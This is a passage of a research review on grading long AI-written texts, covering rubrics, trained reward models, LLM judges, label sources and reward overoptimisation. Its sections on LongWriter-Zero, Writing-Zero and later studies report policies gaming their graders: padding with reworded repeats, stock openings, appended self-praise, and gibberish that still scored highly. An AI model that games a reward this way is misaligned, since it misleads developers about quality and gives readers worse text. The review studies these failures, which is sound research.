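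The human checks are stronger evidence. Three annotators, each with a doctorate or studying for one, independently ranked the reports for each task. Their agreement was initially 63% and rose to about 85% after they discussed the cases where they differed. Liu and colleagues dropped any case where the annotators could not reach a consensus and any where people completely disagreed with the model's scores.

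These checks make the labels more reliable but do not remove the objection. The annotators worked strictly from the same rubrics, so they tested whether the models had applied the rubrics properly, not whether the rubrics favoured the report a reader would find more useful. Dropping the cases where people contradicted the models also left a set on which model judges were more likely to succeed.

### Where the prompted judges went wrong

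Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts from three prompted judges. In 63.5% of them, the judge used criteria that were not in the rubric. In one case, about distillation, all three judges preferred the lower-scoring report for its recent sources and concrete test results, whereas the rubric gave much of its weight to explaining why distillation works better. The judges had not seen the rubric, and a reader might well have agreed with them. These errors show that a verdict depends heavily on the choice of criteria, which is a reason to give the judge the rubric. They are weaker evidence that the judges misread the reports.

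Other errors count against the claim that general models bring reliable knowledge. Two reports on Chinese cinema gave the box office of *Nezha 2* as 154.46 *yi* yuan, about $2.1 billion. Qwen3-235B misread *yi* (100 million) as a billion and called the figure fabricated in one report, but overlooked the same figure in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references to one with 40. It praised details such as a "60.82% power reduction" while conceding that the citations might not be real. Gaps in knowledge and tolerance of missing sources each accounted for 7.7% of the errors. A newer model's training data will include the film, but some events will always be too recent for a judge's training data to cover.

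### Learning the rubric from people's choices

Experts can write good grading criteria, but only slowly and for one question at a time. A language model can write a rubric in seconds, though its criteria may not match what people value. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* by training a model to write rubrics that agree with people's choices.

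They collected over 5,000 research questions and had AI agents write several reports on each. After filtering out weak reports, they kept the best two for each question, because a model learns little about fine differences from a pair with an obvious winner. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared the reports. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

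The rubric generator reads a question and writes a list of criteria, each with a title, a description and a weight. A judge model then rates both reports on every criterion from 1 to 10, and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If w is a criterion's weight and v is the report's rating on it, the report's score is

S = Σ(w × v) / Σw

The generator receives a reward of +1 if its rubric gives the higher score to the report the experts preferred, and −1 if it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preferred report scores 0.8 for evidence and 0.5 for structure, and the rejected one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If evidence has a weight of 3 and structure a weight of 1, the preferred report has the higher weighted average, 0.725 against 0.675, and the reward is +1. Swapping the weights changes the averages to 0.575 and 0.825, so the reward is −1. Over many questions, reinforcement learning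 makes the generator more likely to write criteria and weights that reproduce the experts' choices.

The generator also loses one point of reward if software can't parse its rubric, and gains up to 4 points, before weighting, based on another language model's rating of the rubric's coherence, completeness and relevance. Only the ±1 component depends on human comparisons of reports, so giving the model's rating a heavy weight would favour rubrics that merely look thorough.

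Lv and colleagues tested the generator on questions held out from training. Its rubrics separated preferred from rejected reports better than generic rubrics or those written by prompted models or a model trained by imitation. Using the rubrics as a training reward also improved two report-writing systems on DeepResearch Bench, a public set of research questions. Language models grade that benchmark, so the result on held-out human preferences is the stronger evidence.

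This method combines parts of both views. It learns from the same kind of data as a reward model but produces a list that a person can read, question and edit. However, it takes more computing power to run than a small reward model. During training, Lv and colleagues used 192 GPUs just to run the judge model, Qwen3-235B, whereas a single machine was enough to train the LitBench graders.

### Judges that prefer model-written prose

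Li and colleagues, at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, found that more recent judges can wrongly prefer model-written text to good human writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a high-quality research paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. Without the length limit, models had written two or three times as much and scored higher for it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked only to choose the better section, the judge preferred the model's version to the human original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first text can't explain the result.

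Adding a rubric made the problem worse. The model's version won every time under rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to design. These rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results, and a model could satisfy them by packing a summary of the whole paper into one section. The human authors lost marks for details they had deliberately left out.

No human readers compared the human and model versions in this test. Li and colleagues assumed that the published section was better, as Xia and colleagues did with many of their story pairs. The assumption is reasonable for good papers, and the result fits Xia and colleagues' finding that a common prompted method did poorly when a person had written the best story. The percentages measure a preference for model-written text, and they measure error only if the published sections were better.

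Li and colleagues then tuned the rubrics on expert writing. One model followed a set of instructions to write a rubric for each missing section, and a judge used the rubric to score the human and model versions. Another model looked at the cases where the human version lost and revised the instructions. The researchers repeated this for seven rounds, using eight papers for tuning and five for checking. On the five checking papers, the average score of human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of model sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The tuned rubrics gave credit for concise writing that kept to what belongs in the section.

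Because the rubrics were tuned to score human writing higher, they might reward signs of human authorship instead of quality. Li and colleagues checked this by applying them to papers of high, medium and low quality. The human sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in the high-quality papers, 0.95 in the medium and 0.37 in the low. A rubric that only detected human authorship should have produced similar leads in all three groups, so this is good evidence that the rubrics measure something about quality.

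The judge's ability still mattered. Li and colleagues also tuned rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, and the small judge Qwen3.5-27B continued to rank model writing above human writing on both, while larger judges did not. This supports the claim that a strong general model detects things that a smaller one misses. Good rubrics also worked across strong judges. On the research papers, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 both ranked the human sections higher when they used the same rubrics.

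Li and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter policy with the tuned rubrics as its reward. In blind comparisons, the researchers themselves preferred its paper sections to the untrained version's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. The samples were small, and the comparisons don't show that the trained policy wrote as well as the human authors. A policy can also learn to exploit a rubric.

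### What stated criteria leave out

Even good rubrics may miss part of what people value. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much rubrics miss. They gathered 2.8 million texts with real outcomes, such as votes, prizes and acceptances, and built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, including peer review and creative writing.

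For each task, the study compared two ways of predicting the outcome. The criteria model could use only qualities expressed in words or code. Automated methods searched for criteria that predicted success, the language model Gemma-4-31B or a short program scored each text on each criterion, and another model learned how to combine the scores. The full model was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned directly on the texts and their outcomes, in some versions with the criterion scores as additional input. If the full model predicts better, the difference estimates how much the criteria miss.

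Spangher and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column of the table shows the criteria model's gain over guessing as a share of the full model's gain.

| Outcome | Criteria model | Full model | Gap | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper accepted at the ICLR conference | 0.668 | 0.777 | 0.109 | 61% |
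| Paper highly cited | 0.724 | 0.888 | 0.164 | 58% |
| Story upvoted on r/WritingPrompts | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.127 | 57% |

The criteria model had an advantage over most rubrics because it learned from real outcomes how much each criterion should count. More criteria would probably not have helped much. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668. Spangher and colleagues also estimated the value of criteria they had not found, using a method that ecologists apply to unseen species. If each new search mostly finds criteria already on the list, few important ones remain. They estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031.

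A more serious worry is that the full model may have learned shortcuts. Fashionable vocabulary in an abstract, for example, may predict citations without making the paper better. Spangher and colleagues listed such features for 13 tasks and statistically removed their influence from the full model's scores. On stories, its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria model's. On citations, it fell from 0.884 to 0.773, also above the criteria model's. On acceptance, it fell to 0.654, below the criteria model's 0.668, and they do not count that gap as evidence of unstated taste.

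The corrected full model did no better than the criteria model in ten of the 13 tasks. These ten results are inconclusive, because the correction also removes any real quality that correlates with a shortcut. Even so, they leave the case for unstated preferences much stronger for stories than for peer review as a whole.

The study also provides little evidence about long texts. For the peer-review tasks, the models received only the papers' abstracts and basic details, and for stories, Gemma received at most 6,000 characters, roughly 1,000 words. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good one might include criteria that the automated search missed.

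When the two models picked different stories for the same prompt, the full model's pick was the voters' favourite 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's. For citations, the ratio was 4.4 to 1. On stories written by language models, the criteria model favoured rising tension, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext and voice. Nobody collected readers' opinions of those stories, so it is unclear which model chose better.

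The gap was usually largest for community votes and smallest for expert selections, and it tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision. On the Wigleaf Top 50, a curated list of very short fiction, the criteria model reached 0.605 and the full model 0.593, so the full model had no advantage. A rubric may therefore be enough to predict what a few editors will choose, while a large readership's votes depend more on preferences that only a trained grader has so far learned.

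## The case against trusting a score that has been optimised

Sceptics argue that a grader's rate of agreement with people stops applying once a developer uses the grader to select texts or train a model, because both favour texts that the grader overrates. Supporters of trained graders and of prompted judges both cite this rate, but they usually measure it on texts that nobody has optimised for a high score. Even a grader that closely matches readers on ordinary texts makes some errors, and the harder a developer optimises for high scores, the more of those errors appear among the top-scoring texts.

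### Why selection favours overrated texts

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n selection to an auction, where the highest bidder usually overpays because they have overestimated the item's value. This is called the winner's curse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a grader's score is a draft's quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. This grader picks the better of two drafts 75% of the time. If it chooses among 16 drafts, the winner will score about 2.5 points above the average draft, but about 1.25 of those points will be error.

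The developer in this example still gets a better draft. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule. If the errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, the share of a gain in score that reflects better quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. That share is never negative, so quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. The winner's curse alone is therefore a reason to discount a high score, but not to expect selection to make texts worse.

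Optimisation makes texts worse only if the grader's errors grow as the texts become more extreme. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a grader may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any the grader judged correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common way policies raise a score without improving their answers.

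### A rise and then a fall

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured how far a developer can push a score before quality suffers. Tracking quality with human judges would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, as the reference grader. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the reference grader. Both scores rose at first, but later the smaller models' scores kept rising while the reference grader's score fell.

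To compare different amounts of optimisation, they measured how far it had moved the policy from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy writes a text y, and π(y) is the probability that the optimised policy does, then

KL = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over texts written by the optimised policy

Two identical policies have a KL divergence of 0. If a policy came to produce only a subset of its original outputs, one that previously had a total probability of a twentieth, and kept their relative proportions the same, its KL divergence from the original policy would be ln 20, or about 3.

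Best-of-n selection leaves the policy itself unchanged, but the texts that survive selection have a different distribution, with

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking drafts by score and letting u be a draft's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the best of n has a probability density of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density over winning drafts is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the result is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound and not always exact. The true value can be lower if a policy often writes the same text twice, because choosing between identical copies changes nothing. Two drafts of a long story are almost never identical, so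 the bound should be close for long texts.

With d standing for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the reference score R, measured from the starting policy's average:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the reference score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. Both depend on the method, the size of the training grader and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

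The next table shows the best-of-n curve with invented coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL is 4.

| Drafts (n) | KL | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.72 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.76 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 0.60 |

At a KL of 9, the reference score is a quarter below its peak, even though the average training score of the selected drafts is higher than at any smaller n. Choosing the best of sixteen drafts gives 90% of the greatest possible gain. On these numbers, a developer who picks the best of a few drafts would be far from the point where selection does harm.

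Reinforcement learning uses far more KL to achieve the same improvement, because each step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed. With the same invented coefficients, its curve would peak at a KL of about 400. A KL of 4 therefore means something quite different for the two methods, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare them. When they plotted the reference score against the training score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

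Larger training graders and more data gave higher reference scores and less overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its reference score peaked at almost the same KL. Many developers add a KL penalty to the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the reference score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

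The general shape of the curves is better supported than any particular number. The experiment used a reference grader in place of human readers, a weakness Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so the curves leave out any gap between what that grader rewards and what people want. The models are also four years old. Gao and colleagues thought them too weak to manipulate a grader actively, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

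Later theory gives this shape qualified support. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and several related methods, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows for quality that rises without ever falling. Which pattern occurs depends on how true quality varies with the grader's score, especially among the highest scores. In one simulation with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, they made the training grader wrong only about the top 5%. With about 50 or more drafts, a method that sometimes chose a lower-scoring draft gave average quality around 10% higher than always choosing the top-scoring one.

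### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no tidy law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the largest KL that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

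√min(ln M, K)

A small KL budget, K, limits the gain by restricting how far the policy can move. Once K is large, the gain depends on how much the comparisons reveal about quality, and moving the policy further brings no benefit. The amount of optimisation a grader can support therefore depends on its data, and the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of what the grader has learned unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

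Because logarithms grow slowly, extra comparisons raise the limit only a little. Under the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Doubling the limit reached with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. A developer therefore can't expect to avoid overoptimisation just by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

The theory also suggests why quality falls instead of levelling off. In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, an ideal grader would score each text with the best estimate of its quality that the comparisons allow. Optimising against such a grader would never lower quality, because the expected quality of the chosen texts would equal their expected score. If quality falls, the grader must be scoring some texts higher than its data justify. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests a remedy that lowers the scores of answers unlike those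 the grader usually receives. On school mathematics problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but with the remedy it kept rising. The remedy might suit fiction less well, because readers may want an unusual story.

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference grader and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as training graders. For each training grader, they found the highest reference score reached when it selected from up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest grader, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score and ln M explained 99.0%, which was not a significant difference. √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. This is strong evidence for sharply diminishing returns, but the exact form of the curve is less certain.

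As in the 2022 experiments, a model supplied all the labels. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy, and no answer was longer than 1,024 tokens. Only about 7% of the training prompts asked for creative writing. The law gives a reason to limit optimisation when labels are scarce, but a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training a policy that writes novellas.

### Disguised repetition in LongWriter-Zero

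Long texts give a policy more room to raise its score without writing better. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write outputs of up to 14,000 tokens, including planning. They first trained it on another 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning with a three-part reward and no KL penalty.

- **Length.** Another model, QwQ-32B, estimated a suitable word count for each request. A text within the range received 1, and one outside it received less. If the range was 2,700 to 3,300 words, a text of 1,350 words received 0.5.
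- **Writing.** A classifier reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B, and trained on preferences that people had labelled by hand, scored the overall quality of the text.
- **Format.** The response had to contain one section of planning followed by one finished text, and it lost reward for repeated content.

For each of the three parts, the trainer compared a draft with the other drafts for the same request and put the result on a common scale. It then averaged the three results. Without a common scale, the part with the largest numbers could have dominated the total.

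The resulting policy reached an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1447 on Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests that Wu, Bai and colleagues compiled. DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B tied for second with 1343. On WritingBench, the policy scored 8.69, barely ahead of Qwen3-235B's 8.68. Its weakest area there was literature and art, where it scored 8.4 against Qwen3-235B's 8.7.

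A sceptic has good reason to discount the Arena-Write rating, because its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is the model that Wu, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned to make the writing grader, so the two may share biases. The WritingBench critic also comes from the Qwen2.5 family, and they suspect that such a small model is vulnerable to tricks of wording. They therefore added a comparison judged by GPT-4.1, in which LongWriter-Zero had a win rate above 62% even against the strongest rivals, counting ties as half a win. Three human annotators then compared LongWriter-Zero with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. The annotators called more ties than GPT-4.1 did, which lowered the win rate somewhat, but they still preferred LongWriter-Zero.

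Wu, Bai and colleagues also describe how the policy exploited its reward. It often began texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning", because the writing grader scored them well. It inserted sophisticated-sounding terms where they added nothing, because the grader had a mild bias towards them. It also padded its texts with slightly altered versions of earlier passages.

The padding shows how separate rewards can combine badly. The length reward increases with word count, and the repetition penalty applies to sentences that match earlier ones, so a policy can raise its score by rewording an old passage. A reader of a 5,000-word report would soon notice that the fourth section restates the second, but a grader can miss it when the wording differs. Wu, Bai and colleagues added a better repetition detector and checks on structure, which they say greatly reduced the most common tricks without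 eliminating them. They don't report how often the tricks occurred, so it is hard to judge how much of the high score came from them.

### Self-praise and gibberish in Writing-Zero

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a policy to write. Both started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been trained as an assistant. The first used a classifier reward model trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing. As in LongWriter-Zero, training raised the probability of drafts that scored above the average for their prompt.

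The alternative used a generative reward model that compared two texts. The model wrote principles suited to the request, criticised both texts against them, and scored each from 0 to 10. Jia and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 of the clearer writing pairs. It received a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower, with a smaller positive reward when the two scores were less than 2 points apart.

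This grader can't score a text in isolation, so Jia and colleagues also changed how the policy learned from it. The policy wrote a group of drafts for each prompt, and the trainer picked one at random as the reference. Every draft that beat the reference received 1, and every other draft received −1. The trainer discarded prompts where the verdicts were more lopsided than 12 to 4 in a group of 16, since an unusually strong or weak reference does little to distinguish the other drafts. Because the reference came from the current policy, the standard rose as the policy improved.

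Both policies sometimes added a passage explaining how well the text met the request, but they differed greatly in how much they wrote about their own work. Lengths in the table are presumably in tokens.

| Policy | Mean length | Self-explanation | WritingBench | In-house grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base, untrained | not reported | not reported | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained with the classifier | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
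| Trained with the alternative (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |

Self-explanation made up 22% of the average response from the first policy and under 5% from the second. It accounts for about 60% of the difference in length. The classifier evidently rewarded 400 tokens of praise at the end of a story, which are of no use to a reader.

The first policy's WritingBench score is more worrying. Its responses turned into gibberish early in training and became largely unreadable, yet it scored 8.87, higher than any other model Jia and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. The policy had never trained against the WritingBench critic, so the critic must share a weakness with the classifier. Using a second grader may therefore not protect against this problem, and high WritingBench scores for other heavily optimised policies, including LongWriter-Zero, deserve some suspicion.

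Before either grader was used for training, the classifier matched people's preferences on 64.7% and 62.8% of pairs in two sets of Chinese writing, compared with 57.5% and 54.8% for the generative reward model. A developer who chose between them by agreement would have picked the classifier, but training against it produced a policy whose writing was unreadable. This is among the most direct evidence for the sceptics' argument in the research on long writing.

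The two runs differed in the kind of grader, its training data and the rule for updating the policy. Any of these could explain the result, so it does not show that comparing texts in pairs solves the problem. The in-house grader that scored Writing-Zero higher is also a classifier. Jia and colleagues trained it on human annotations of responses to the test requests. They report that it agrees closely with human judgement but give no figure for the agreement.

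Their human evaluation used a second pair of policies, trained from a model that could already write well. On 166 requests, people preferred the policy trained by the alternative method 28 times and the one trained with the classifier 18 times, and called the rest ties. A difference that small could easily be chance. Training with the classifier seems to have done much less damage when the starting model was better.

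Rubrics don't remove the problem either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model trained on rubric scores repeated itself more than the untrained model, with a repetition score of 13.58 against 11.51. Strings of stray symbols also appeared in the middle of its stories. Another version, which was trained on pairwise comparisons, with its training material in a planned order, scored 7.52. As in Jia and colleagues' study, the cause of the lower score is uncertain because two things changed at once.

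### When optimisation helps

Defenders of optimised scores can accept most of this and still argue that moderate optimisation usually improves the texts. Every curve in Gao and colleagues' account rises before it falls. In Jia and colleagues' human evaluation, people preferred the policy trained by the alternative method 47 times and its starting model 13 times, with 106 ties, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Training the same starting model with the classifier also helped, judging by the in-house grader's score, which rose from 3.31 to 3.69. The alternative method raised it to 3.93.

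LongWriter-Zero also supports the reply. Wu, Bai and colleagues trained two policies from the same further-trained base model, one by imitating existing long texts and the other, LongWriter-Zero, by reinforcement learning. The first reached a rating of 971 on Arena-Write, compared with 1447 for LongWriter-Zero. The judge's shared ancestry may have inflated the gap, but the human annotators also ranked LongWriter-Zero above two leading open models of the time. A policy can evidently pick up stock openings and padding and still become a better writer overall. These faults cast more doubt on the size of the measured gain than on whether there was one.

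The reply is less useful in practice, because the training score keeps rising both before and after the peak. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) saw this in October with a much newer policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both when they trained it on the LitBench story grader and when they trained it to write counselling replies. On an outside counselling benchmark, the policy peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and ended at 3.37, while its training score kept rising. The same rise and fall appeared with three different judges.

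Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling grader. They listed the faults that the policy had exploited, such as asking several questions at once, and added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply avoided them. The repaired grader was right on 78.6% of test pairs, compared with 78.5% before. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the faults were new, so fixing the known faults had not protected the grader from others. Accuracy on the test pairs did not predict the fall either time.

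Looking for new faults during training worked better. Every few steps, a large model read a sample of the policy's replies and wrote penalties for any bad habits that the grader seemed to reward. A smaller model then applied the penalties to each new reply. With these penalties, the counselling policy peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. This method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared, and only if the large model identifies it as a fault.

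A developer can instead stop at the peak, but finding it takes information from outside the training grader. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing the best n needs a sample of texts scored by both the grader and a more trustworthy source. A stronger model may be good enough for short answers, but for long stories and reports, people may have to read the optimised texts in full, which is the expense developers were trying to avoid by using a grader.

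## Whose judgement the grader has learned to predict

A grader's agreement with people means little unless the reader knows which people. The LitBench grader predicted Reddit votes well but did no better than guessing on three tests labelled by experts. Those tests also used different texts, so the change in labels may not fully explain the result. Labels for long texts come from five main sources.

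| Source | What the labels measure | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reader votes | What users of one site liked | Timing, length, the author's reputation, one community's taste |
| Paid raters | What people prefer when paid to read | Hasty reading, widely differing tastes |
| Experts | How good a text is by trained standards | Few raters, high cost, tastes learned from the same teachers |
| Other language models | How a model applies its instructions | Model biases, which a grader trained on the labels may copy |
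| Overlap with a reference answer | How much wording a text shares with one good answer | Low scores for good texts that differ, high scores for copying |

How two graders compare can change even from one set of votes to another. UltraRM-13B, an open reward model, and a newer 12-billion-parameter grader that Li, Wang and colleagues trained both matched about 70% of the Reddit votes in LitBench. On 1,959 pairs from LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, UltraRM scored 59% and the newer grader 65%.

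### Labels from a language model

Language models are the cheapest source of labels in bulk. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGenAlign*, used OpenAI's o3 to label 33,000 pairs of responses. The tasks were answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarising BBC articles. o3 compared each pair on invented content, coverage, conciseness and, for the web questions, citation of sources, with most weight on the first two. It judged every pair three times, and the majority verdict became the label. The tasks require a model to read source material, but the responses are short, often only a few sentences.

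Zhang and colleagues report 81% agreement between these labels and human judgements on 300 pairs, 100 for each kind of task. Three annotators who had majored in journalism compared each pair using the same criteria as o3, and their majority verdict matched o3's on 77% of web questions, 83% of restaurant descriptions and 82% of summaries. The check therefore shows that o3 applied the criteria much as people did, but not that readers would have chosen those criteria. In describing the check, Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another.

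A classifier reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on o3's labels agreed with o3 on 85.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model. If the classifier disagrees with o3 on 14% of pairs and o3 disagrees with people on 19%, the classifier would agree with people about 72% of the time, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. Depending on how the errors overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 67% to 95%.

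Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with the classifier, but only the classifier and o3 compared the new responses with the old ones. Two sets of questions with known answers provide better evidence. When the classifier picked the best of four responses by Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 46.4% on one set and from 14.6% to 24.9% on the other. The classifier had evidently learned something about correctness that did not depend on o3's opinion, though these results are little evidence of how well it judges prose.

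Checking one model's labels against another's can make the labels seem more reliable than they are. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60. Human readers agreed with each other much less, with a kappa of only 0.17.

### A grader tested on screenwriters' choices

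For *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters judged more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. For each pair, they read character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part, then chose one of the two continuations. The screenwriters gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair in both orders. They kept the analyses only for the roughly 1,400 pairs where both of Gemini's verdicts matched the screenwriter's. That is at most 35% of the pairs, while two independent random verdicts would both have matched 25% of the time.

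The grader, a generative reward model built on Qwen2.5, first learned to imitate these analyses. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This stage used the screenwriters' remaining pairs and others on which several language models all agreed, whichever text came first. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers got extra weight, to focus training on what the grader had not yet learned. An appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, which is hard to reconcile with the main text, so the share of human labels in training is uncertain, though screenwriters labelled all 500 test pairs.

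| Grader | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Trained generative model, 32B | 68.3% |
| Trained generative model, 7B | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.0% |
| Trained classifier, 32B | 54.1% |

The larger generative model's lead over the prompted judges, both from 2025, is probably real. The classifier did poorly, although classifiers did best in LitBench. The difference may be because LitBench supplied about ten times as many human choices.

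Li, Lei and colleagues then used the 32-billion-parameter grader to train a 72-billion-parameter policy. On 300 new prompts, people preferred its stories to those the same model wrote before reinforcement learning 72.4% of the time and preferred the earlier stories 17.5% of the time. The rest were ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the policy won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. In the most useful comparison, which changed only the grader, the policy trained with the generative model had a 62.7% win rate over the one trained with the classifier. The policy learned from excerpts of at most 2,000 characters, so these results apply to scenes and not to whole stories.

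It is hard to say whether 68.3% is good without knowing how often two screenwriters would make the same choice.

### Expert ratings in HoWToBench

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoWToBench*, did measure agreement between experts. Their benchmark has 1,302 Chinese writing tasks, from fiction to contracts. For 221 of them, 36 annotators with backgrounds in writing rated texts by nine language models on a scale from 1 to 5. Two annotators rated each text, giving nearly 4,000 ratings over two months. The pairs of ratings had a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87, which is very high for judgements of writing.

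These figures may overstate how far independent experts agree. The five annotators who agreed most with the others re-checked every rating, and Feng and colleagues don't make clear whether they calculated agreement before or after that. An appendix gives a kappa of 0.56 and a correlation of 0.67 for experts on two of the three kinds of task. A similar study would probably find agreement closer to these lower figures.

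Feng and colleagues used the ratings to test automatic methods. In their own method, Tree-of-Writing, a language model first sets how much weight qualities such as logic and language should have for the task. Judges then score each quality, and a formula combines the scores. This keeps a judge from changing the weights partway through an evaluation. The judge in the main comparison was GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

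| Method | Correlation with experts on the models' average scores |
|---|---|
| Tree-of-Writing | 0.93 |
| Judge with a detailed rubric | 0.89 |
| Judge that plans its own criteria | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| BLEU-1 (words shared with a reference text) | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.46 |
| BLEURT (a small neural model of similarity) | −0.19 |

Tree-of-Writing's agreement with experts, at 0.93, is not directly comparable with the experts' agreement with each other, at 0.87. The experts' figure compares ratings of single texts, while the table compares average scores for nine models, and averaging over 221 texts cancels most of the errors. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.93 runs from about 0.70 to 0.99, so the lead over the rubric means little. A developer who wants to pick the best draft needs a grader that is accurate on single texts, where GPT-4o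 and GLM-4 correlated very poorly with the experts, although all the judges tested had correlations above 0.5 with one another.

Overlap with a reference failed to match the experts' judgements when models wrote from an outline. ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.06 with the experts on that task, compared with 0.87 when models filled a gap in an existing text, where the surrounding paragraphs limit what can follow. Repeating up to three paragraphs of a text also raised the average BLEU score from 24.7 to 28.9, so training a policy on BLEU would reward padding.

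### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose that in every pair of stories, 70% of readers prefer the same one. A grader that always picked the more popular story would match a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and no grader could do better without information about that reader. Two randomly chosen readers would agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A grader can therefore agree with readers more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority preference.

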